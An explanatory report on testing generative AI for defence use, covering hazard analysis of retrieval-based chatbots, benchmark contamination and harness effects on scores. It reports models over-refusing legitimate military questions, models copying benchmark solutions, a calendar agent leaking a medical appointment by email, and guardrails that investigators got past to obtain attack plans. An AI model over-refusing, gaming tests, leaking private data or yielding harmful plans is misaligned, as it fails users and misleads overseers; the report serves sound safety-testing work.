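# Testing generative AI before it is fielded in defence systems

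## What is being fielded, and how defence systems are normally tested

Generative AI is software that produces new content, such as text, images or computer code, in response to an instruction. A common military form is the large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large quantities of text to predict which words come next. This training enables it to draft, summarise, translate and answer questions. Test and evaluation is the defence term for measuring how a system performs and judging from the measurements whether it is fit for its mission. Armed forces have tested aircraft, missiles and radios this way for decades. The established method suits language models poorly, partly because of how the models work and partly because of the assumptions behind the method.

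Much of the work soldiers and officials now give these systems is paperwork, though some of it is closely related to operations. According to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, the head of the Pentagon's generative AI task force told a conference in November 2026 that one of his team's tools had cut the time needed to write a spot report, a short account of an event on the ground, from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. That figure measures time saved, not accuracy. The US Army also has a chatbot that answers recruiters' questions about waivers and procedures from a curated set of approved documents.

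Military use of generative AI has grown very fast. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose platform, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the department had 80,000 AI users that month and that GenAI.mil had 1.5 million by June (DefenseScoop, 2026). On 24 September, Graham (2026) reported that the platform had drawn more than 2 million users in one week. Some 3 million military and civilian workers have access to it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The Maven Smart System, a command and targeting platform developed by Palantir, grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, and Terrill (2026) reported that Maven was handling about 6 million pages of text a day. Maven also analyses drone video and satellite imagery,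 so its user count doesn't show how many people use language models. None of these figures measures quality, and in June Fortune (2026) judged that it was still unclear whether the resulting work was any good.

### One question through the AI stack

The user of such a system sees a chat window, which is one part of an AI stack. The stack is the whole fielded system: the model, prompts, document search, data sources, guardrails, interface and connected software. The vendor supplies a model or product and makes claims about it. The contractor builds or integrates the stack for the defence customer, and may be the same company as the vendor. GenAI.mil is a fairly typical stack. Its functions include chat, file uploads, answers drawn from users' own documents, web search and stored chat histories, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military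 Operations* (2026), and each function adds to what has to be tested.

Take an invented case. An intelligence analyst at a headquarters types: how many air-defence launchers have arrived at the northern port since Monday?

The contractor's software puts standing instructions in front of the analyst's question (answer only from the supplied reports, cite each one, use the house format) and often adds the earlier part of the conversation. If the instructions omit today's date, "since Monday" in the question has no fixed meaning. An earlier exchange about a different port may also influence the answer.

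A model's training text ends before anyone uses the model, so it does not include this week's intelligence reports. Contractors therefore often use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents and gives them to the model to answer from. Usually, software has already cut the reports into passages and converted each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and gives them to the model with the question. The search may miss the latest report because nobody has indexed it yet, or return passages about the southern port when the question is about another port, because the wording is similar. It may also return two reports of the same three launchers, with nothing to show that they describe a single sighting.

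The documents are a separate source of error, since even a perfect search of a bad collection returns bad passages. Collections can also be large. For example, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is moving the data of GAMECHANGER, a search tool holding more than 50,000 defence policy documents, into GenAI.mil. Someone has to make sure that a search of such a collection does not present a superseded instruction as current.

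The model then composes an answer, one word or part of a word at a time. Given two reports of three launchers each, it may write "six". It may drop the word "possibly" from an uncertain report. Or it may add that the launchers came by rail, when no report mentions how they came. That last error is a hallucination, meaning output stated as fact that is false or that the supplied sources do not support. A model can hallucinate even when retrieval has supplied the relevant passages, because it still writes the sentences and can go beyond those passages. However, BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that the Pentagon's launch announcement for GenAI.mil presented the grounding of answers in stored Google search results as a way to prevent hallucinations. Some service members worried that the search results could corrupt the answers.

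Guardrails, the filters and rules that check a model's inputs and outputs, can block too much or too little. A filter written to stop requests about weapons may refuse an analyst's legitimate question, and a looser one may allow something that policy forbids.

Finally, the interface turns the answer into a report, and connected software may pass it on. A citation can point to the wrong document. A shared map can show "6" to people who never see the passages behind the number. Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom raised a less obvious problem at the conference MeriTalk covered. An AI system with access to maintenance, supply, readiness and deployment records could combine them into an assessment of which units are most vulnerable, which may be more sensitive than any of the records it came from.

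A failure mode is a way a system goes wrong. Counting one sighting twice and refusing a legitimate request are different failure modes and need different repairs. An analyst who reads a wrong count, such as "six launchers", cannot tell whether the search, the source reports or the model caused the error. A tester can trace the error if the vendor and contractor allow them to keep the retrieved passages.

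### Developmental and operational testing

Defence organisations traditionally divide testing into two parts. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the US Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes this division as it developed for aircraft.

Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building a system. It covers components, subsystems and the integration of hardware and software, and checks whether the system meets its technical specifications and the terms of the contract. In operational testing, typical users operate the system under conditions as close as possible to combat, to determine whether it can accomplish its mission. For the port question, a developmental test would check whether the search returns the right reports and whether the citations match. An operational test would have ordinary headquarters analysts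 use the tool with a realistic flow of reporting and assess whether their assessments improved.

The programme office writes a master plan in advance, with thresholds, evaluation criteria and decision points. For aircraft, developmental and operational testing do not overlap. A system that fails developmental testing goes back to the engineers, and one that fails operational testing goes back to the developmental stage. A system that passes both goes to operational units and reaches "initial operating capability" when an ordinary unit can use it effectively. Development and testing end when the system reaches "full operational capability", which may be several years later.

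The committee found that this sequence had served most Air Force weapons well for some 70 years but fails for AI and software. Fielded models are certain to meet conditions that their training data did not contain. Their developers work in cycles of training, evaluation and retraining, so there is no finished product as the sequence assumes. The committee also found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for integrating, testing and sustaining AI. In the few cases it knew of, such as Project Maven, programmes had added AI capabilities after fielding, outside the usual acquisition route. Harper reports that the deputy defence secretary ordered the Maven Smart System's conversion into a formal acquisition programme only in March 2026, when it already had tens of thousands of users.

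The committee was writing about AI in general, and its main examples included image recognition and autonomous vehicles. Its argument about unfamiliar conditions applies readily to language models, but the part about retraining applies less well because a military customer that rents a commercial model usually leaves the training to the vendor.

### The guidance written for AI

In May 2024 the CDAO (2024) published a set of testing frameworks that divide the work into four areas:

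- Model testing examines the model with its data and algorithms, including bias, resilience and drift, the change in a model's performance over time.
- Systems integration testing asks whether the AI works inside the larger system: whether it functions reliably, exchanges data properly and stays secure.
- Human-systems integration testing looks at the people using it, at how far they trust it, how much mental effort it demands and how well they can see what it is doing.
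- Operational testing assesses effectiveness, suitability and survivability in realistic scenarios.

The division is useful because a good result in one area does not imply a good result in the next. For example, a model can pass the first kind of test by summarising supplied passages well, even if the search component that selects its passages in use retrieves the wrong ones.

It is unclear how much force the frameworks still have. There is no known public notice of their withdrawal, but the CDAO offered them only as guidance and as a first step towards more detailed guidebooks. The office has since lost much of its expertise. DefenseScoop found in fiscal 2026 budget papers that the CDAO's chief technology officer post no longer existed, and reported that many senior leaders and technical staff had left.

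Besides the frameworks, there are instructions and manuals, which set what a programme must do, and guidebooks, which explain how to do it, according to CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers developmental testing. The main text for operational testing is the department's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). As issued in December 2024, the manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled with the right answer. It does not apply to generative AI, but states that it will be updated when procedures for generative AI mature. The exclusion does not forbid operational tests of language models, but testers have to work out the procedure themselves.

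Allies have made more general commitments. NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 aims to bring all AI systems under a verifiable framework of testing and evaluation, according to *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI* (Callahan, 2025).

### Where pass-or-fail testing breaks down

A pass-or-fail test needs a known set of conditions, a stable response, an agreed right answer and a system that stays the same after the test. All of these requirements are hard to meet with a language model.

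Testers fly an aircraft at some speeds and use aerodynamic theory to judge when they can safely infer how it will behave at the speeds in between. The Department of Defense's developmental-test office has pointed out that machine learning lacks such a theory, which makes it hard to infer from tested conditions to untested ones. For a language model, the range of untested inputs is very large because users can type whatever they like. An analyst who asks about "launchers" may get a different answer from a colleague who wants the same fact but asks about "SAM systems", so a successful test with one wording does not guarantee that the model will handle the other.

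Edge cases are harder still. An edge case is a rare or extreme input or condition, within the intended use, on which a system may fail. Callahan gives an example from image recognition rather than language models, in which a surveillance system watches a convoy of identical commercial pickup trucks of a type that both civilians and irregular fighters drive. He argues for testing against thousands of ambiguous scenes like this one, because near-perfect accuracy on clean test images proves little about how a system will handle them.

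Tests of a language model also need to be repeated, because the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. The model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the software usually picks among them partly at random. If the double count of launchers appears in one run out of twenty, a tester who asks the question once will miss it nineteen times in twenty and record a pass. Repeated runs let the tester estimate the failure rate and state how uncertain that estimate is.

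The hardest part of testing a generative model is often deciding what counts as a right answer. A count of the launchers at a port can be checked against the true number, but two experienced analysts would summarise the same forty reports differently, and both summaries would be good. DoD Manual 5000.101 lists accuracy, precision and recall among its measures for AI models, and all three require someone to mark each output right or wrong. Callahan, who works at Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations of the kind he recommends, argues that no simple accuracy score can show whether a model's plans properly weigh military advantage against harm to civilians. He proposes simulated scenarios and scores for qualities such as reasoning and factuality within each field of use. This is probably the right direction, but the scores depend on people's judgements about what a good plan looks like,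 and combining them into one percentage hides those judgements.

Some faults can be found only by comparing many answers. Callahan cites a benchmark by Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, in which models were more likely to recommend escalation when advising the United States or Britain than when advising China, Russia or India. Each recommendation might look defensible by itself.

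The results of even a thorough test soon go out of date because vendors release new models every few months. Pentagon policy now makes deployment within 30 days of a model's public release a main purchasing criterion, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). A new model may follow the same standing instructions differently, refuse different requests and make different mistakes with the same retrieved passages. Until someone repeats the tests, the earlier results are evidence only about the old model.

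The National Academies recommended, in effect, that testing never stop. This means monitoring the fielded model, recording the conditions in which it behaves differently from what testers expected, and testing each new version under both the old conditions and the new ones. Commercial tools for this kind of monitoring exist, but many are designed for a constant, high-bandwidth connection to the system, which forward units often lack, especially in a crisis.

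## Defining the use and ranking what can go wrong

Testers cannot cover everything that users might type. To choose what to test, they need to know what people will use the system for and which errors would do the most damage. A test programme therefore starts with a written statement of intended use and a written hazard analysis, which is a structured search for the ways a system can lead to harm.

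### The statement of intended use

A statement of intended use names the users, the decisions they will make with the system, the data it will draw on and the uses the programme forbids. For the invented port tool described earlier, it might read, "Trained intelligence analysts at the headquarters use the tool to find and count military equipment in reports from the past 30 days. The counts go into a daily assessment, which a second analyst reviews. The collection holds only English-language reports. Nobody may use the tool to choose targets."

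Each of these sentences affects the tests. The test subjects should be trained analysts, not the contractor's engineers. The search has to leave out reports older than 30 days. Testers have to check whether the second analyst's review catches errors. They can skip translation tests, but they should still include a report in another language in the collection to see what happens.

The data need particular care. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), which is about AI in general, gives the example of a model that will not be accurate in below-freezing weather because it has no training data from such weather. A customer that rents a commercial language model usually can't inspect its training data, but can describe the age, format and language of the documents that the stack will search, and how often they contradict each other.

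Testers should also test forbidden uses, because a ban in the user manual does not prevent them. They should ask the port tool to choose targets, then record whether it refuses, warns the user or answers without a warning. If it answers, the programme can add a control, or accept that people will use the tool this way and test it for that purpose.

A general-purpose platform such as GenAI.mil is harder to describe. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers can secure narrow, task-specific agents (models that can call other software and act through it) more easily than general ones, because a wide scope makes it difficult to write precise safety requirements. A wide scope causes the same difficulty for a chatbot that only answers questions. One way to deal with this is to write a separate statement for each use with serious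 consequences.

The same model can need different tests for different jobs. Suppose a navy officer asks it to draft a memo about a change to the leave rules. The officer knows the rules and reads and corrects the draft, so most mistakes take a few minutes to fix. Useful tests would check whether the draft keeps the facts the officer supplied, follows the house format, and takes less time to correct than a memo would take to write from scratch.

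Suppose a maritime analyst gives the same model a ship's declared manifest, some port records and several old reports, and asks what the ship is carrying. A commander may send a boarding party based on the answer. Testers need cases in which they know the real cargo, including some in which the manifest contradicts the port records, a report describes an earlier voyage, or the correct answer is that the records do not show what the cargo is. They also have to count false alarms and missed weapons separately. If one ship in a hundred carries weapons, a system that never reports weapons is right 99% of the time about whether they are aboard, but it misses every shipment.

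### Systems Theoretic Process Analysis

Once the use is clear, analysts can search for hazards. A common method is Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which is based on engineer Nancy Leveson's work on how accidents happen. Older methods divide a system into parts, estimate how likely each part is to fail and combine the estimates. Leveson and Thomas object in the *STPA Handbook* (2018) that many accidents happen without any part failing. For example, neither the sensors nor the software on the Mars Polar Lander had broken, but the software treated signals from the unfolding legs as a sign of landing and shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface.

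AI stacks can go wrong in the same way, as when accurate summaries of two reports lead to the same launchers being counted twice. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) found in *From Silos to Systems* that current analyses examine the training data or the model in isolation and overlook hazards that come from interactions, so they adapted STPA to AI.

Analysts begin with losses, the outcomes that people with a stake in the system would find unacceptable. These can include deaths, a failed mission or a leak of sensitive information. For the port tool, one such outcome would be losing an aircraft and its crew.

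Analysts then list the hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. For example, "the daily assessment gives a wrong launcher count" is a hazard, and "the model hallucinates" is one possible cause of it. Analysts who start from that cause may overlook others, such as a search that missed a report. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards. Analysts then restate each hazard as a constraint, such as "the assessment must not give a count that the reports do not support".

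The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what directs whom and what information comes back. The commander gives tasks to the analyst, who queries the AI stack, receives an answer with citations, and decides whether to publish it. Drawing the diagram can expose a flaw before anyone runs a test. For example, if the second analyst has to approve the count but sees only the finished text, that analyst doesn't have the information needed to notice an error.

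Analysts go through every action in the diagram and work out when it would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas give four types of unsafe control action, illustrated here with the analyst's decision to publish a count:

- Not acting when action is needed: the analyst publishes no update after more launchers arrive.
- Acting when the action does harm: the analyst publishes "six" when two reports describe the same three launchers.
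- Acting too early, too late or in the wrong order: the analyst publishes before the latest report is in the search index.
- Stopping too soon or going on too long, for actions that last: the analyst stops updating the count while launchers are still arriving.

Each entry has to state the context, because publishing a count is what the tool is for and is unsafe only in certain circumstances.

The last step is to write causal scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could happen. The analyst may publish "six" because the answer cites two reports and nothing shows that they share a source, or because the deadline is ten minutes away and the passages are slow to open. In other scenarios, the action is correct but something goes wrong afterwards, as when the analyst corrects the count to three but the shared map still shows six. Testers can set up all these situations.

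STPA is a worst-case method. Leveson and Thomas require analysts to keep an unsafe action in the analysis even if a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may fail or may not suit the situation. Human review of the output is one such safeguard, so the analysis has to cover what happens when the reviewer misses something.

*Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024) is an early military example. It applies STPA to a proposed question-answering system for planning orders, which can run to more than 100 pages each. Schulker, who works at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, listed 17 unsafe control actions, including a search that fails to return relevant records, an answer that arrives too late and a human who does not oversee the outputs. He then checked which kinds of published metrics were relevant to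 each one. Some were irrelevant to the losses, and he found nothing in the language-model literature of the time that helped measure cyber and information-security risks. A team that starts from popular benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, can easily measure things that do not matter to its mission and fail to test for leaks.

The method is well established in some software companies. *STPA for Software Systems* is by Klein, Holthaus and Barroso of Google, where Barroso has applied STPA and a related method to dozens of critical internal systems. But makers of machine-learning products seldom use any method to look for hazards in advance, according to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025).

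### MITRE's hazard analysis for RAG systems

*Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems* (Charnetzki and Pomales, September 2025) adapts STPA to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The work was part of the support that MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, gives the Pentagon's developmental testers. In the paper's fictional example, a business-development specialist uses a RAG system to find trends in competitors' activities and answer senior leaders' questions quickly. Charnetzki and Pomales treat this business intelligence work as analogous to military intelligence. Their ratings illustrate the method and are not measurements of a fielded military system.

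Charnetzki and Pomales built a reference model that other programmes can reuse, to address three practical problems. Even experts found it very difficult and slow to produce a reasonably complete list of hazards from scratch. Long lists overwhelmed programme managers and users. Existing catalogues of AI risks often described hazards in ways that testers could not turn into tests, particularly when they had little access to the AI model.

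A user enters a query, the retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system generates an output, the user acts or makes a decision, and harm may follow. At the query stage, the hazards are improper and malicious use, and the safeguards include access controls, vetting of inputs and user training. At the output stage, the hazards are unacceptable quality, such as an answer that is wrong, incomplete or too certain, and unacceptable content, such as leaked sensitive information. Before acting, the user may detect a bad output by checking where it came from. At the action stage, safety depends on whether the user can override or correct the output, and on whether the user relies on the system too much or too little.

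This path produces six critical hazard scenarios. AI specialists use a set of discussion questions to rate the technical risk of each one, and users and mission specialists rate its impact on the mission. The table gives the business example's ratings and the test approaches for each level. In red teaming, testers act as attackers or as people misusing the system. A model card is a document, usually written by the vendor, that describes a model.

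| Scenario | Technical risk | Mission impact | Test approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable quality output goes undetected | High | High | System: tests of whether users detect bad output. Capability: correctness and relevance of answers. Component: retrieval and faithfulness metrics. Model: benchmarks and model cards |
| Malicious user succeeds in generating malicious content | High | Moderate | System: red teaming of guardrails. Capability: red teaming of robustness. Model: benchmarks and model cards |
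| User relies on the system too much or too little | Moderate | Moderate | System: user tests |
| User cannot correct unacceptable quality output | Low | High | System: user tests of corrections and fallbacks |
| User engages in unauthorised use | Low | Moderate | System: red teaming of guardrails. Capability: red teaming of robustness |
| System generates unacceptable content from a harmless prompt | Low | Low | Capability: red teaming. Model: benchmarks and model cards |

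The system level includes the human user as well as the software. The capability level is the RAG system as a whole, which testers judge by its answers. The component level separates retrieval from generation, so testers need to see the retrieved passages. The model level covers the language model and the embedding model, which turns text into the numbers that the search compares. The several levels give a test team options when the vendor restricts access. But tests at one level can't replace tests at the others, because model-level tests address only three of the six scenarios, and the only tests for reliance and correction involve users.

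Undetected poor output ranks highest because it is the only scenario rated high for both technical risk and mission impact. The likely reasons appear in the discussion questions, where specialists consider whether users will ask for complex reasoning or synthesis, whether the data contain contradictions, whether the answer requires inference, and how users will judge its quality. The specialist in the example wants trends, which may not appear in any single document, and leaders want quick answers, which leaves little time for checking. Intelligence analysts often work under the same conditions.

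The scenario's place on the path also matters, because the later safeguards depend on the analyst noticing that "six" is wrong. An analyst who notices loses a few minutes, but one who believes the number has no reason to override it or turn to a fallback, so it reaches the commander.

The order of the remaining scenarios is less certain, because Charnetzki and Pomales give no formula for combining the ratings for mission impact and technical risk. If a programme scores low, moderate and high as 1, 2 and 3 and multiplies the two ratings, malicious use gets 6 and output that users cannot correct gets 3. If it ranks by mission impact first and uses technical risk only to break ties, uncorrectable output moves ahead of malicious use. Multiplying the scores gives a false impression of precision, since nobody has shown that "high" is three times "low". A programme should choose its rule before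 it sees the ratings.

### Turning the top hazard into test requirements

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) gives "the system should be safe" as an example of a constraint too vague to test. A usable requirement states the conditions, what the testers will measure and the result the system must reach (the acceptance threshold). For the port tool, the risk of undetected poor output could lead to these three requirements, which use invented figures.

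1. Users detect errors. Typical analysts, working to their normal deadline, each receive 100 answers, of which 20 contain an error that testers have planted, such as a double count or a missing "possibly". On average, an analyst must catch at least 18 of the 20 errors and reject no more than 8 of the 80 correct answers. Without the limit on rejections, analysts could pass by rejecting everything.
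2. The stack reveals conflicts. Testers write 50 questions for which the collection holds two reports that conflict or may describe one sighting, and run each question ten times. The answer must state the problem and cite both reports. No more than 5 of the 500 answers may give a single count without qualification. Testers keep the retrieved passages for tracing failures.
3. The stack admits missing evidence. Testers remove the reports that contain the answer, then ask 50 questions ten times each. In at least 490 of the 500 runs, the stack must state that the reports do not answer the question. In no run may it support a count with a passage that does not contain it.

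A stack could meet the requirements on conflicts and missing evidence but fail the one on detection, for example if users need three clicks to reach the citations. The people who will bear the consequences of an error should set the thresholds, and the testers should advise them on what they can measure.

The ranking also helps a programme divide its testing time. For the port tool, most of the hours analysts can spare should go to the detection test, while a scenario with two low ratings might get only a short run of standard prompts. Each ranking applies to only one use of a model. In the memo example, undetected poor output would rank lower because the officer already knows the leave rules and will notice most errors. A leak of personal data might rank higher.

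### Limits of the ranking

The ratings are expert judgements, and other experts might reach different ones. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside a generic AI company. They warn that different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. They consider this normal for such methods, which are meant to make judgements open to inspection but cannot remove them. A programme can at least have two groups rate the scenarios separately, record their reasons and discuss the differences.

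Leveson and Thomas rank results by the losses they lead to, and deliberately avoid arguing about which scenarios are more likely. MITRE's version includes how common a hazard is likely to be in its rating for technical risk, which is reasonable when testing time is short. But if experts wrongly rate a hazard as low, it may get almost no testing, leaving no evidence to correct the rating. Every scenario should therefore get at least a small test.

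A reference list can also miss hazards. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more. They are promoting their own method, though, and a method that finds more than others can still miss some causes. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) reports a more direct check, although on a drone swarm guarding a base rather than a language model that answers questions. A defending team used the security version of STPA to anticipate attacks, and an opposing team designed 21 attacks. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of them (52%), and 10 of the 21 at least partly succeeded. The teams had identified the same losses and most of the same hazards, so the gaps were mainly in the detailed scenarios.

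The 52% comes from a single exercise about deliberate attacks, so it should not be applied to accidents with a chatbot. Still, a programme that adopts MITRE's six scenarios should treat them as headings and look for its own cases under each, ideally with a second team looking for what the first missed. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) has since proposed a more formal procedure for writing scenarios, partly so that reviewers can find gaps.

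STPA takes time. Leveson and Thomas claim that it costs much less than older methods, but Tetteh and colleagues describe its cost as the main obstacle to wider use. To reduce this cost, engineers have begun using language models to draft the analysis. Without controls, such tools may cite nonexistent safety standards and keep no record linking a prompt to the result. Tetteh and colleagues built a tool with checks against these faults, and it listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. When the tool analysed its own design, it recovered, with a pair of stronger models, 18 of the 21 principles written to govern its analyses, and 12 with a weaker pair. A model's draft may be useful as a second list to compare with the experts' own, but its length does not show that it is complete.

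Agents need more scenarios than systems that only answer. MITRE's path has a person between the output and the action, but an agent may act without that person. Doshi and colleagues describe a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. When a user adds a private medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting, the agent moves the meeting and sends a colleague an email that reveals the appointment. Each action is ordinary, and the harm comes from the combination. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that an AI can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard.

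To prevent a loss of privacy, Doshi and colleagues propose a rule that an email may not contain data that should be kept from its recipient. Software outside the agent can enforce this rule. Other rules can require a step, such as notifying everyone after a change, or require the user to confirm a doubtful step. In a formal model of the system, the rules prevented the violations and still let the agent reschedule meetings. Nobody has yet shown this for a fielded military agent. Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025), at the German research organisation Fraunhofer, also used STPA to identify risks in language-model tools for safety-critical work, and concluded that their proposed remedies still needed testing in real settings.

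Timing also matters more with agents. Carlucci and colleagues found that slow monitoring can make a valid control ineffective. A supervisor may have a working cancel button for a logistics agent, but it is of little use if the agent has placed 200 orders before the first alert appears.

The number of combinations also grows quickly. An agent with three tools has 9 possible ordered pairs of tool calls, counting repeated use of the same tool, and an agent with 20 tools has 400. Analysts can't write a scenario for every pair, but they can start with those in which one tool reads sensitive data and the next sends data out or changes a record. If the contractor adds a twenty-first tool, the analysts need to review 41 new pairs before the new version reaches users.

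## Checking a vendor's claims against tests of one's own

The thresholds for the port tool apply to one stack doing one job. Vendors more often advertise a model's score on a public benchmark, and buyers have to judge whether that score will hold for their own work. Even an honestly reported score may not, because the model may have trained on the test questions, the questions may be faulty, or the vendor may have run the test with software and settings that the buyer will not have.

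### Leaked questions and faulty questions

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from public software projects. A model reads a bug description and writes a fix, which passes if it satisfies tests the model cannot see. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after three engineers had checked each problem, and vendors came to report their scores on it routinely. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting them, for reasons given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026).

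One reason was contamination, meaning that test questions or their answers were in a model's training data. The problems and their solutions are public, and many developers train on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for material they could only have learned in training. Each reproduced the original human-written correction, or exact details of the problem text, for some problems. Google's model did so given only a problem's identification code. In another case, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the problem, and its written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced that parameter.

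The other reason was faulty test items. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its older models had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the description never gave, such as a particular function name, so they rejected corrections that worked. Others checked for functions that nobody had asked for. The faulty problems make up about 82, or 16%, of the full set, but the audit did not cover the remaining 362 problems.

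Contamination raises scores and overly strict tests lower them, so a buyer can't simply subtract a few points to get the true figure.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with a final human judgement found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and a separate group of engineers found 249 (34.1%). A pass rate of 80.3% is about 587 tasks. The review's count leaves only 531 sound tasks, so at least 56 of the passes came from broken ones. By the engineers' count, at least 105 did. Some of the broken tasks had tests so loose that an incomplete fix could pass.

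OpenAI sells models, so it gains if people blame low scores on the benchmark. But the evidence of contamination also weakens its own high scores, and others had found similar problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one person's audit of the whole set, which estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's figure is higher, partly because it also includes tasks that were too easy to pass.

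Military tests can have the same faults. Many field manuals are public, so a model may have trained on the text that a tester uses to write both the questions and the answers.

### One model, two scores

A harness is the software that gives tasks to a model, carries out the model's actions and controls how much of the earlier exchange stays in the model's input. Changing the harness can affect a score more than changing the model's settings.

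ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the test, published two scores on the same day for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long exchanges. The higher score cost about $19,000 to produce, and the lower one about $26,000.

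The two runs also differed in reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts. The 62.7% came from the "max" setting and the 99.9% from the lower "high" setting. With both harnesses set to "high", the scores were 54.8% and 99.9%. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter.

OpenAI had argued for this kind of harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old messages, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI argues that it trains and sells its models with these settings on, so a plain harness understates what customers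 get. ARC Prize keeps the plain harness because it treats every vendor's model alike.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply at different stages of a purchase. A buyer needs the shared harness to choose between vendors and, after choosing one, needs results from a harness that works like the contractor's stack. OpenAI notes that the two settings come with its newer developer interface, so a contractor who built on the older one may be selling a system that performs closer to the lower score.

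Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. News coverage compared the 99.9% in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW had made this comparison itself. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. Neither figure measures how well Astra would read shipping reports for an intelligence analyst, since the games in the test have fixed rules and a definite goal.

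A model's name alone doesn't identify what somebody tested. EdgeRunner AI, a company that sells language models to armed forces, put a set of military questions to xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. The model answered 58.1% of them with its reasoning mode off and 16.6% with it on, as FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*. A buyer who sees only "Grok 4.1 Fast" on a slide does not know which mode is on offer.

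### From a model's score to the buyer's stack

Even a clean score from the right version measures only how well the model does the benchmark's tasks. *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition* (Chandrasekaran, Mayer and Frase, 2025), a Virginia Tech-led survey of how people test language models, lists common benchmarks for each ability. Those for recognising the tone of a text include film reviews from IMDb and customer reviews from Yelp. A model that can tell a positive review from a negative one may still miss the difference between a confident intelligence report and a doubtful one. The survey found that public benchmarks barely reflect the range of work a fielded model will meet, and that most stay the same over time. Their overall scores also don't show where a model fails.

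EdgeRunner's tests show that a model's refusal rate can depend heavily on the choice of questions. Command R+, a general-purpose model, refused 80.8% of the questions army veterans wrote and 27.6% of a larger set generated by another model. Both sets were meant to cover legitimate military requests.

The rest of the stack also adds differences. In the same tests, Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave a blank response to 12.8% of the veterans' questions. FitzGerald and colleagues think the cause was probably a filter that runs alongside the model, which a military customer could perhaps have removed. A contractor may also compress a model to fit on a small computer, which can make it less accurate.

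Vendors' claims about guardrails also need checking. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the guardrails on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had failed to stop its investigators from developing detailed plans for terrorist attacks (Dille, 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*).

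### What a buyer's access allows

How much of this a buyer can check depends on their access. Chandrasekaran and colleagues sort purchases by what the testers can see and when they can test.

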